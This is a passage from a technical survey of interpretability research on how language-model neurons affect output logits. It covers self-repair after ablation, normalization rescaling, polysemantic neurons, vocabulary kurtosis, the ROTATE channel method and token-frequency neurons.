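Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a gentler intervention on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They multiplied the activation of one layer-23 neuron by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For a majority of the questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore influence both "Austin" and "Sacramento" as answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it boosts similar tokens together. The researchers measured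 the probability of the correct capital for each question, not the logits of all capitals at once. The neuron may raise capitals directly, or it may activate later neurons that do, since eight more layers follow its own.

### Why the model's response differs from the direct effect

If directional ablation in the full model barely changes the logit of " An", the result is ambiguous, as a toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows. In the toy model, a component contributes *x* to an output, and something downstream adds f(x). If f(x) = −x, the downstream part erases the contribution, so the output is zero whether or not the component is active. Alternatively, f(x) can be zero while the component works normally, but replace the component's contribution when it is missing. Removing the component has no effect in either case, but its boost reaches the output only in the second.

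McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the source of compensation changed with depth. When they disabled layers early in the network, later attention layers compensated most. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less than before, and the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream change.

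Smaller disturbances also cause compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of single attention heads with output from unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If the replacement lowers the head's direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, especially for heads in later layers. Because the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes predicted the correct token better without the head, no fixed correction factor can convert a direct effect into a total effect.

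Part of the repair came from specific neurons. After one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B was replaced, the neuron that compensated most in the final MLP layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less once the head's contribution was gone. Different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

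A further part involved no component at all. If σ is the final normalization factor before the ablation and σ′ the factor after it, the logit changes by

Δz = (σ/σ′ − 1)z + (σ/σ′)ΔDE

where *z* is the original logit, measured from the vocabulary average, and ΔDE is the change in the direct effect. Removing a component usually makes the stream shorter, so σ/σ′ is above 1. With a ratio of only 1.02, a token with a logit of 12 gains 0.24 from the first term. If it loses 0.5 through the direct effect, it ends up only 0.27 lower, so nearly half of the loss is hidden. A token with a logit of 4 would gain only 0.08. The rescaling therefore helps two tokens unequally if one is much more likely than the other, which could pass for a difference in how strongly the neuron promotes them.

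Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they caution against treating the figure as precise. (Elsewhere in the paper, the 30% is a share of the self-repair, not of the direct effect.) *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 Small with σ frozen and with σ free to change. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero in a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm. Most single neurons disturb the residual stream less than a head does. Freezing σ made no significant difference for the 100 random last-layer neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested.

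A component's direct effect on the logits can mislead when later layers erase its output, as happens in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked how much of a first-layer attention head's output remained in the residual stream at each later point. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 90.7% of that output. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, 91% of it remained after the third layer, compared with 12% normally, so the six heads erase the output in response to what the first-layer head writes.

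Direct logit attribution, which measures each component's direct effect on the logits, still credits the first head. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appears to raise the logit of " bottom" relative to " top". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text. They built four prompts like this one, each with a token whose logit the head's output happens to raise, and got the same result every time.

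If later layers erase nine tenths of a write vector in this way, its effects on " an" and " An" shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A later component that specifically suppresses " an" would change the ratio. Measuring both logits after an intervention can therefore help distinguish erasure from suppression of one token, even when neither total effect matches its direct effect.

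Researchers still disagree about what self-repair is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), from Lexsi Labs, argues that it is mostly a fixed opposing response that is active even before an ablation. On a task about judging facts, 68 of 81 downstream directions in four models responded in proportion to the strength of the signal, with or without an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that in Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads one at a time made backup heads contribute more and suppressing heads contribute less. Cutting only the direct connections to the backup heads didn't reproduce their response, so it depends on more than the missing direct input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main circuit, then looks for weak components that have become important. Similarly, one could remove a neuron and check which other neurons now raise " An".

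### What newer attribution work finds

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reads neurons' effects through the unembedding matrix, then measures their direct effects by altering only the path from each neuron to the output. For the top neurons of MLP 10, the results of the two methods differed only in magnitude. This supports using a late neuron's weights to identify the pattern of tokens it promotes, but not to determine its total effect.

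In Llama-3.2-1B, attribution often traces a generated token to the output of a single neuron. This is an informal observation, with no count of how often it happens and no test of removing the neuron. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports component counts and removal tests for a model of GPT-2 Small's size that Oskin trained himself. When opposing contributions were allowed to cancel, a median of 53 neurons and attention channels accounted for 90% of a prediction, compared with about 24,000 when signs were ignored. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors lowered the token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct effects. Removing equal numbers of random components rarely changed the prediction.

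Oskin recommends measuring the margin, which is the token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor, because a change common to all logits cancels out. A change in σ still rescales the margin, so it doesn't cancel completely. But the margin can hide a shared boost. If " though" is the top prediction and " however" its closest competitor, a neuron that raises both equally has no direct effect on the margin.

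Arora and colleagues' main benchmark also misses shared boosts. They found that about 200 MLP neurons almost fully account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are". The score was the difference between the two verbs' logits, so a neuron that promotes both forms equally doesn't directly change it. For questions about capitals, they instead used the sum of the top five logits, which does count shared boosts. Two attribution studies can therefore disagree about whether a neuron matters just because they use different scores.

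Attribution also gives a reason to be cautious about reading tokens from write vectors alone. Oskin finds that a neuron's contribution depends about equally on its weights and on when it activates, and that the write vector alone narrows down the tokens only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. In gated models, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations, so the tokens listed as most promoted were the most suppressed.

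### A worked protocol for two tokens

If a neuron promotes both " though" and " however", a researcher can test whether similarity explains the shared boost. The researcher chooses the pair before inspecting this neuron's weights, for example from a list of words with similar uses. The researcher then folds the gain into the output directions, subtracts the vocabulary average, and compares the pair's cosine with those of matched controls. The last step is to fit the regression over the other neurons in the layer, with " though" as the reference.

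Suppose both output directions have the same length, the weights on both tokens have a standard deviation of 1 across the layer, and the neuron's weight on " though" is 8. Here are three possible outcomes, all with invented numbers:

| Cosine | β | Weight on " however" | Similarity term | Prediction from β | Excess (standard deviations) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.7 | Similarity accounts for most of the boost |
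| 0.50 | 0.55 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | Similarity to " though" accounts for half |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.7 | Similarity accounts for very little |

The outcome in the top row would support the explanation. The cosine predicts most of the neuron's weight on " however", and that weight is not unusual for a neuron that promotes " though" so strongly. Reversing the roles would give " though" an excess of 6.3 standard deviations. This is consistent with the explanation, because a neuron that writes mainly toward " though" should have a larger weight on it than its weight on " however" predicts.

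With weights of 8 on both tokens, each token's boost is much larger than its similarity to the other predicts, so similarity alone doesn't explain the shared boost. The neuron might write toward each token separately, or it might write only what the two have in common. Other tokens similar to both, perhaps " although" and " nevertheless", can help distinguish these possibilities. If the neuron raises them too, it probably writes a shared component, and if it doesn't, it probably learned to raise this pair specifically.

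The outcome in the bottom row would refute the similarity explanation because the two output directions are nearly orthogonal. The neuron still looks ordinary in the regression because neurons throughout the layer raise both tokens for some other reason.

If the weights support the explanation, the next step is to run the model on new texts that activate the neuron. If a/σ is 0.5, the neuron directly raises " though" by 4 logits and " however" by 2.5. Removing the direction of " though" from the write vector should then directly lower " though" by 4 and " however" by 2. The later layers and σ should be free to respond during the run, and both logits should be measured against the vocabulary average, never against each other. The control is to repeat the run with random vectors of the same length in place of the direction of " though".

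If the logit of " however" falls by about 1, and by almost nothing in the random runs, the shared direction also matters in the running model, although about half of its effect is offset. If the logit falls no more than in the random runs, the total effect does not support the similarity explanation. The split of the direct logit weights would still be correct. One would then have to examine the later layers in the unaltered run to find out whether they were already erasing the boost or replaced it only after the ablation.

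## Neurons that promote several nearly orthogonal groups of tokens

Even if " though" and " however" have nearly orthogonal output directions, neuron 1921 of GPT-2 Large could promote both by writing the sum of the two directions. Similarity between the directions wouldn't explain why training led one neuron to promote both tokens, so there would have to be another reason.

### Sums of orthogonal directions

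Take *K* output directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Their sum has length √K, so the write vector of length 1 that contains them in equal parts is

w = (1/√K) Σₐ uₐ

where the sum runs over the *K* directions. The cosine of *w* with each direction is 1/√K, because the other directions contribute nothing to the dot product. That gives 0.5 for four tokens and 0.1 for a hundred.

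A neuron that writes equally toward four orthogonal tokens has a cosine of 0.5 with each. That is about 18 times the standard deviation expected by chance in GPT-2 Large's 1,280 dimensions, so the four tokens would stand out clearly in the neuron's list. The best match among 50,000 unrelated tokens has a cosine of about 0.12 by chance, so once a neuron writes equally toward more than about 70 orthogonal tokens, unrelated tokens start to rank above them.

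A neuron can promote more tokens at once when the tokens form groups of similar tokens. Suppose a neuron writes equally toward four groups of four tokens, where tokens in the same group have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and tokens in different groups are orthogonal. The neuron then has a cosine of 0.42 with each of the 16 tokens, compared with 0.25 if all 16 were orthogonal. By the Gram matrix formula, 82% of each token's weight is accounted for by the other three tokens in its group, and none by the 12 tokens outside it. Similarity therefore explains why the tokens in each group rise together, but not why one neuron promotes all four groups.

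There is some evidence that GPT-2 uses sums like this, though in its neurons' input weights rather than their output weights. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, tried to match these weights in GPT-2 Small with unweighted sums of nearly orthogonal vectors, mostly token embeddings. For over 80% of first-layer neurons, they found a sum whose cosine similarity to the neuron's input weights was at least 0.5. The sum for one neuron includes "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said". Another mixes "CNN" and "NBC" with "Cold" and "lying".

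The cosines alone are weak evidence, because the researchers chose the tokens by how well they matched. By a rough calculation, a random vector in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the sum of its 40 best matches among 50,257 random token vectors. The coherent lists are stronger evidence, because a random vector would be very unlikely to pick out four verbs of speech.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

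*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some neurons represent "strange mixtures of ideas".

Superposition is a separate property. A network has features in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Some of the features' directions then have to overlap. The definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a decoder can recover each feature's value despite the overlap.

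Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The features are not in superposition, because their directions are orthogonal and there are as many dimensions as features, but both neurons respond to both features. A neuron that promotes four unrelated groups of tokens is polysemantic by definition, but this doesn't show that the model has features in superposition.

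### Why unrelated groups might share a neuron

Tokens may share a neuron because they fit the same contexts. The training loss shows why this doesn't require similar output directions. For a neuron in the last layer, with σ held fixed, gradient descent changes the write vector at each position by

Δw = η(a/σ)(u_next − Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ)

where u_next is the output direction of the token that actually came next, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. With a positive activation, the update adds the direction of the next token and subtracts the average direction that the model predicted. If " though" follows in some of the texts that activate the neuron and " however" in others, both directions build up in *w*, whatever the angle between them.

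*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes a related argument about sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a model's activations using only a few active units at a time. The paper attributes the merging of two concepts to how often they occur together rather than to their correlation. Two independent concepts that each occur in 90% of texts have zero correlation, but they occur together in 81% of texts. The parallel with output tokens is loose because only one token can come next. The closest counterpart would be two tokens that are often both plausible at the same position.

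A shortage of neurons could also cause one neuron to promote unrelated groups of tokens. In toy models, a small network learns to compress many features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When two features share a dimension, reading one also picks up part of the other, but this interference does little harm if the two are rarely active at the same time. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) finds that many features get either a whole dimension or none, depending on how much they affect the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, features of intermediate importance get a fraction of a dimension in this model only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as the values of rarely active features usually do.

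A third possible cause is chance, which can operate even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. Suppose each feature lands on one neuron at random. With equal numbers of features and neurons, 26% of the neurons get at least two features, and with twice as many neurons as features, 9% still do. Sharing a neuron is harmless if the features never occur together, but if they often did, the interference would raise the loss and training would tend to separate them.

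The write vector alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because the gradient adds both directions whether the neuron is active in one kind of context or in two unrelated kinds. Other evidence could:

| Explanation | Likely next tokens when the neuron is active | Retraining from a new random seed | Adding more neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same contexts | Often both groups | The same groups tend to share a neuron | Sharing can persist |
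| Too few neurons | Usually only one group | The pairings can change | Sharing should largely disappear |
| Chance | Usually only one group | The pairings change | Sharing becomes rarer but doesn't disappear |

Early checkpoints could provide further evidence for the chance explanation if they show that the neuron already slightly favored both groups at the start of training. The test with more neurons is hard to interpret in a language model because nobody knows how many features it has. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* also presents chance and a shortage of neurons as compatible explanations, so both could help explain the same neuron.

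Another possibility is that the groups are related. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs share one word form with several senses. On the output side, a neuron that promotes " spring" together with words for seasons and words for coils might have an output vector that points toward a single token whose neighbours relate to its different senses. One would therefore have to check whether an ambiguous token connects the groups before looking for a reason they share a neuron.

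*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five models with GPT-2 Medium's architecture, each trained from a different random seed. It counts a neuron as universal if its average best correlation with neurons in the other models exceeds a baseline from randomly mixed neurons by more than 0.5. In one model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, and the share was 4.2% for the GPT-2 Small architecture. Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart in another training run. We would expect this if chance or a shortage of neurons explained the groupings, but it doesn't rule out shared contexts, since another run could divide the same work differently among its neurons.

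### Vocabulary kurtosis

Searching for polysemantic neurons requires some measure of how a neuron's effects are spread over the vocabulary. Vocabulary kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardized direct logit weights:

Kurt(s) = average over tokens of ((sᵢ − s̄)/SD)⁴

Here s̄ is the average weight and SD the standard deviation over the vocabulary. The fourth power makes a few extreme weights count for far more than many moderate ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, though some researchers subtract 3 to make it zero. Gurnee and colleagues don't subtract 3. They use cosines instead of dot products so that longer output directions don't count for more.

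The sums from the start of this section show how kurtosis depends on the number of groups. The values below come from an idealized calculation with 1,280 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, where every token the neuron doesn't promote has a random direction.

| What the neuron writes toward | Cosine with each promoted token | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 34 |
| Four similar tokens | 0.84 | 58 |
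| Four orthogonal tokens | 0.5 | 11 |
| Four orthogonal groups of four similar tokens | 0.42 | 17 |
| A hundred orthogonal tokens | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Kurtosis falls as a neuron divides its write vector among more unrelated groups, but a neuron with four unrelated groups still has a kurtosis far above 3. High kurtosis therefore shows that a neuron's effect is concentrated on a few tokens, but not that those tokens are related.

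Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis, skew and variance to sort neurons into types. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew, meaning that their extreme weights are mostly positive. One raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and one lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons have high variance instead, because they affect most of the vocabulary. One raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others.

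Partition neurons show that one neuron can promote a very large group of tokens that have little similarity to each other. If 25,000 tokens each have a cosine of 0.1 with a write vector, the average cosine between them needs to be only 0.01. The limit of 1/√K applies to exactly orthogonal directions, and even a small shared component lets a neuron raise far more tokens together.

In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them near the end. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models, which suggests that GPT-2's tied embeddings aren't responsible. Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token did belong to the group they suppress. The researchers think these neurons act when the group is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression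 neurons for the same group together give a better-calibrated estimate.

These neurons have recognizable groups, several of which, such as years or tokens with a leading space, are defined by a single property. Later case studies have also favored clear examples. Gerstner and Schütze mostly chose the OLMo-7B neuron with the highest kurtosis in each of their classes. Such studies show that coherent neurons exist, but they don't measure how common unrelated groups are among other neurons.

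### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, a method for finding the separate groups of tokens within a neuron. It uses only the neuron's weights and the unembedding matrix, without running the model on any text. The idea is that a polysemantic neuron with low kurtosis may be a mixture of several directions with high kurtosis.

As support, they looked at neurons that other researchers had identified as encoding one concept each. The median neuron in this group had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis began near that of a normal distribution and rose sharply early in training. So neurons that encode one concept tend to have high kurtosis. But ROTATE relies on the converse, that directions with high kurtosis correspond to single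 concepts, and the calculation above shows that this need not be true.

The method starts from a neuron's weight vector *w* and searches for a vector *v* that minimizes

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where *z* lists the dot products of *v* with all output directions, and Kurt is the version with 3 subtracted. The first term rewards concentration on few tokens, and the rest penalizes moving away from *w*. The constant λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.3, raising the kurtosis from 5 to 50 lowers the loss by 0.64, which is enough to pay for a drop in the cosine with *w* from 1 to 0.36.

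To move *w*, ROTATE uses a Householder reflection, which flips the part of a vector that lies along some direction *h*:

v = w − 2(w·h)h/|h|²

The method starts with a random *h* and adjusts it by gradient descent. A reflection preserves length, so *v* is as long as *w*, but it imposes no other restriction, because setting h = w − v takes *w* to any *v* of that length. Kurtosis and cosine don't depend on length, so the loss alone determines the result. This explains why combining two reflections, which gives a rotation, made almost no difference in the experiments.

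Once the search finds a vector, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme values in *z*, for example those more than four standard deviations from the mean. Masked tokens no longer count toward the kurtosis, so the next search must find other tokens. The researchers repeated this 50 times per vector and named the results vocabulary channels. They also masked known glitch tokens from the start, because their extreme lengths would otherwise skew the search toward them.

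For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has channels that promote different groups of tokens. When its activation is positive, one channel promotes "positive" and "negative", another promotes closing brackets in code, and a third promotes dashes. When its activation is negative, its channels promote "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and forms of "wait". The strongest negative activations occur in phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", so "wasn't" and "until" plausibly share this neuron because they appear in related contexts.

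Neuron 6528 in the same layer is harder to explain this way. The researchers describe it as suppressing words for riding and for mechanics while promoting words for parents. Chance or a shortage of neurons would explain that mixture more easily, but the token lists aren't enough to tell which.

### How much of the result follows from the method

ROTATE would return concentrated, distinct lists of tokens for almost any vector, because its loss rewards concentration and masking keeps each search away from tokens already found. When Avrahamy and colleagues omitted masking, 20 searches with different random starts mostly found the same channel. Such lists are therefore not enough to show whether the channels are really parts of the neuron.

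One piece of evidence is that 50 channels together reconstruct the original vector *w* with a cosine above 0.95. The paper also reports the explained norm, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to that of *w*, but gives it as 0.72 in one passage and as approaching 1 in another. Only 0.72 fits a cosine of about 0.95, because that cosine leaves an error about 30% as long as *w*.

Reconstruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss keeps every channel close to *w*. The repeated searches without masking reconstructed *w* with a cosine of only 0.42, which suggests that a typical channel has about that cosine with *w*. If vectors each had a cosine of 0.42 with *w* and were otherwise random, the sum of 20 would have a cosine of 0.90 with *w*, and the sum of 50 would have 0.96. The paper reports 0.88 after 20 channels with masking. Channels unrelated to the neuron's actual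 groups could therefore reconstruct *w* about as well.

To check that channels do more than reorder a neuron's own top tokens, the researchers took 20 gate vectors from Gemma-2-2B-it and looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the original vector's list. They found that 97.1% of these tokens ranked outside the top 200, with a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. They conclude that channels reveal tokens that the ordinary list never reaches. But this result raises a more serious doubt, because channel tokens typically rank hardly higher than randomly chosen tokens, which would have a median rank of 128,000. Some channels may have their main tokens at the negative end of the original list, which would bring the median closer to the middle.

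If write vectors behaved the same way, a neuron would give about half of its channels' tokens no more direct logit weight than it gives a typical token. The loss allows this. Suppose that *w* has the kurtosis of a normal distribution, and take any four similar tokens that it doesn't raise. In the idealized setting above, with λ = 0.3, a vector with a cosine of 0.42 to *w* that otherwise points toward these tokens has a loss of −0.52, while *w* itself has a loss of 0. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor this vector over *w*, even though the neuron doesn't promote these tokens.

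Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether the channels depend on the random start. Across four runs on 50 gate vectors, matched channels had an average cosine of 0.9. But the loss depends only on *w* and the unembedding matrix, so searches on a random vector might be just as repeatable. Running ROTATE on random vectors would show how much of the structure comes from the unembedding matrix alone.

### What the ablations measure

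To test the output side, the researchers removed one channel's direction from a write vector and checked whether the neuron still expressed the channel's tokens. They used Patchscopes, a technique in which a model puts the content of a vector into words. The prompt contains three examples of an item followed by its copy, such as "cat" and "cat". In place of a fourth item, they inserted the write vector at the input of the first layer, scaled up to the size of a token embedding. They then sampled many continuations from the model and measured the share of generated tokens that were among the channel's top 50.

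Removing a channel lowered the share of its own tokens by 87% to 90% on average, across two layers each of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by 14% to 24% on average. In one example, removing the "wasn't" channel of neuron 9005 lowered the share of its tokens from about 18% to about 2%.

The effect of removing a different channel varied widely, with a standard deviation between 55 and 60 percentage points. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, removing another channel would have lowered the share in a third or more of cases. The channels are therefore separate on average, but many individual pairs may interfere. The average increase isn't surprising, because removing one group leaves more room for the others among the generated tokens.

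The test gives the model a write vector as though it were an input token, at a scale far beyond what the neuron adds in normal use. All the layers then process the vector, so the test also doesn't measure next-token logits. In Gemma, which has tied embeddings, a vector that points toward a token's output direction also resembles that token as an input. That generally isn't true in Llama 3.1, which has untied embeddings, so it is less clear why the method works about equally well there.

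The paper compares its method with others only on the input side. The researchers had a language model describe each channel of the gate vectors and write sentences that fit the description, then checked whether these sentences activated the neuron more than neutral ones did. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of sparse autoencoder features and 17% to 25% by chance. A simpler method that repeatedly takes the top 50 tokens from the neuron's list and masks them reached only 10% in Gemma. FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals that also maximizes kurtosis, reached 25%.

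These results suggest that the channels contain information about a neuron's inputs that the ordinary token list omits. However, the descriptions also drew on real texts that matched each channel, so the scores don't test the token lists alone. Better descriptions of when a neuron is active also don't establish which logits it raises.

Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE can find only features aligned with the vocabulary, so it misses neurons that work in directions orthogonal to the output directions, such as the confidence regulation neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. They also note that their main experiments cover only two layers in each of two models.

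A more direct test would extend the two-token protocol to whole groups. It would compare the original write vector's direct logit weights on each channel's tokens with its weights on matched control tokens, then remove one channel at a time. If the neuron writes toward several groups, removing one channel should lower the logits of that channel's tokens and leave the other groups' logits nearly unchanged.

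## Shared effects from token frequency and the final normalization

A neuron can also change nearly every logit at once without writing toward any particular group of tokens. It can write along a small component that many output directions share, or it can change σ, the number that the final normalization divides by. In both cases, logits can change together even if the tokens' output directions are nearly orthogonal.

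### A shared component that pairwise cosines miss

Suppose every output direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with some unit vector *c*, and the remainders are orthogonal to *c* and to each other. The cosine between any two tokens is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In GPT-2 Large's 1,280 dimensions, that is 1.4 standard deviations above zero, so for a single pair it looks like chance. But a neuron with a write vector of length 10 along *c* has a direct logit weight of 2 on every token. (A whole vocabulary of remainders can't be exactly orthogonal in 1,279 dimensions, but nearly orthogonal ones give the same result on average.)

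With one token as the reference, the similarity term accounts for only 4% of this neuron's weight on any other token. But small similarities add up, and by the Gram matrix formula, 100 reference tokens together account for 81%.

This neuron has no effect on predictions, because it adds the same number to every logit. A shared component changes predictions only if tokens contain different amounts of it. Suppose half of the tokens have a cosine of 0.2 with *c* and the other half −0.2, so that all pairwise cosines are 0.04 or −0.04. If a/σ is 1, the same neuron raises half of the logits by 2 and lowers the rest by 2. The probability of any token in the first half, relative to any token in the second, then grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

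Spectral analysis can find such a component because it uses the whole vocabulary at once. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the unembedding matrix splits the residual stream into orthogonal directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly a unit vector along it changes the logits overall. In the example with two halves, the average squared component along *c* is 0.04, which is 51 times the value for an average direction (1/1,280). With 50,257 random output directions, the largest such ratio would be about 1.3. If the cosines with *c* were only 0.1 and −0.1, the average squared component along *c* would still be 13 times the value for an average direction, while the spread of the pairwise cosines would only rise from 0.028 to 0.029.

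### Directions that encode token probability

Token frequency is a plausible source of such a component. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, explain why. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens. Averaging over many texts gives

average of log pᵢ = uᵢ·h̄ + constant

where h̄ is the average normalized final vector. The average log probability is therefore linear in the output direction. Cho and colleagues then replace it with the log of the average probability, which is close only if a token's probability doesn't vary much. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 in 1% of contexts and one in a million elsewhere. Its average probability is 0.5%, but its average log probability corresponds to about one in a million. So the derivation alone doesn't establish that output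 directions encode average probability.

The measurements are more convincing. Cho and colleagues averaged each token's predicted probability over 8,192 text samples, then fitted a linear regression to predict the log of this average from the token's output vector. The adjusted R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.89 in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 0.86 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.88 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.001 for random targets. The regression also avoids the difficulty with cosines, because it fits equally well after any invertible change of coordinates.

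If a neuron writes along the fitted direction, its direct logit weights equal the regression's predictions up to a scale factor and a constant. In GPT-2, those weights would have a correlation of √0.892 = 0.94 with the tokens' log average probabilities. A single neuron can thus raise the logits of common tokens relative to those of rare ones across the whole vocabulary.

Only the top few principal components, the directions in which the output vectors vary most, correlate strongly with token probability. As a causal test, Cho and colleagues moved one token's vector at a time along the fitted direction, aiming to multiply or divide the token's average probability by up to 20. They typically missed the target by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 3 when the vector was left unchanged. The test altered token vectors rather than the residual stream,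 so it doesn't show that any neuron uses this direction.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the stream itself in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions per model, which are coordinates of the last layer with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments. Setting Pythia-12B's 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When only those 36 coordinates were kept, the model's top prediction was " the" for 15,272 of the fragments. Zeroing 36 random coordinates instead changed the accuracy by at most 0.1%.

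The outlier dimensions add an almost constant amount to each token's logit. In Pythia-12B, they add about 5 to the logit of " the" even where the model predicts " States", which it can do because the other coordinates outweigh them. Five of the eight models fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the logits, and in StableLM-12B they favored no particular token. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are the only two of the eight with tied embeddings, but tying doesn't rule out encoding token probability, since GPT-2 has tied embeddings and encodes it strongly.

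In Pythia-12B, the last layer's write vectors vary most along directions that often have their largest entries in the outlier dimensions. For one of these directions, 25 of the 43 extreme entries were in those dimensions. Such uneven variance can raise the correlation across neurons between two tokens' weights. Suppose two common tokens each have a cosine of 0.2 with a frequency direction and 0.04 with each other, and the write vectors have 25 times as much variance along the frequency direction as along any other. The formula uᵢᵀΣuⱼ then gives a correlation of 0.51 between the neurons' weights on the two tokens. This shared boost would look ordinary in a test that compares a neuron with the rest of its layer, and the cosine between the two tokens would not explain it.

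Large groups of tokens can also share a first character. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines the directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. In layer 25, it reports 114 directions for which at least 90 of the 100 most raised or most lowered tokens begin with the same character. One affects tokens that begin with R, though its examples include "_RI" and "getR" (the count ignores spaces and evidently allows some exceptions). A neuron that wrote along such a direction would change the logits of many tokens that have little in common except a letter.

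### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act through token frequency, starting with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. From that text, they calculated each token's frequency pᵢ and defined

vᵢ = log pᵢ − (average of log p over the vocabulary)

If a neuron adds 0.1*v* to the logits, a token becomes twice as probable relative to one that is 1,000 times rarer.

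As in their test of σ, the researchers held each last-layer neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, but this time they repeated the measurement with the logits' component along *v* restored to its original value:

z̃ = z′ + ((z − z′)·v/|v|²) v

The logits are *z* before the intervention and *z′* after it. If restoring this one component removes most of the effect on the loss, the neuron acts mainly by shifting probability between common and rare tokens. Stolfo and colleagues measure the share removed as 1 minus the ratio of the remaining effect to the total effect.

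The researchers found such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. The measure reached about 0.6 in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, so even the clearest examples have other effects. It is a ratio of average absolute changes, and it was clearly negative for several neurons in both models, which happens when a neuron's effect through frequency partly cancels its other effects. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of similar web text.

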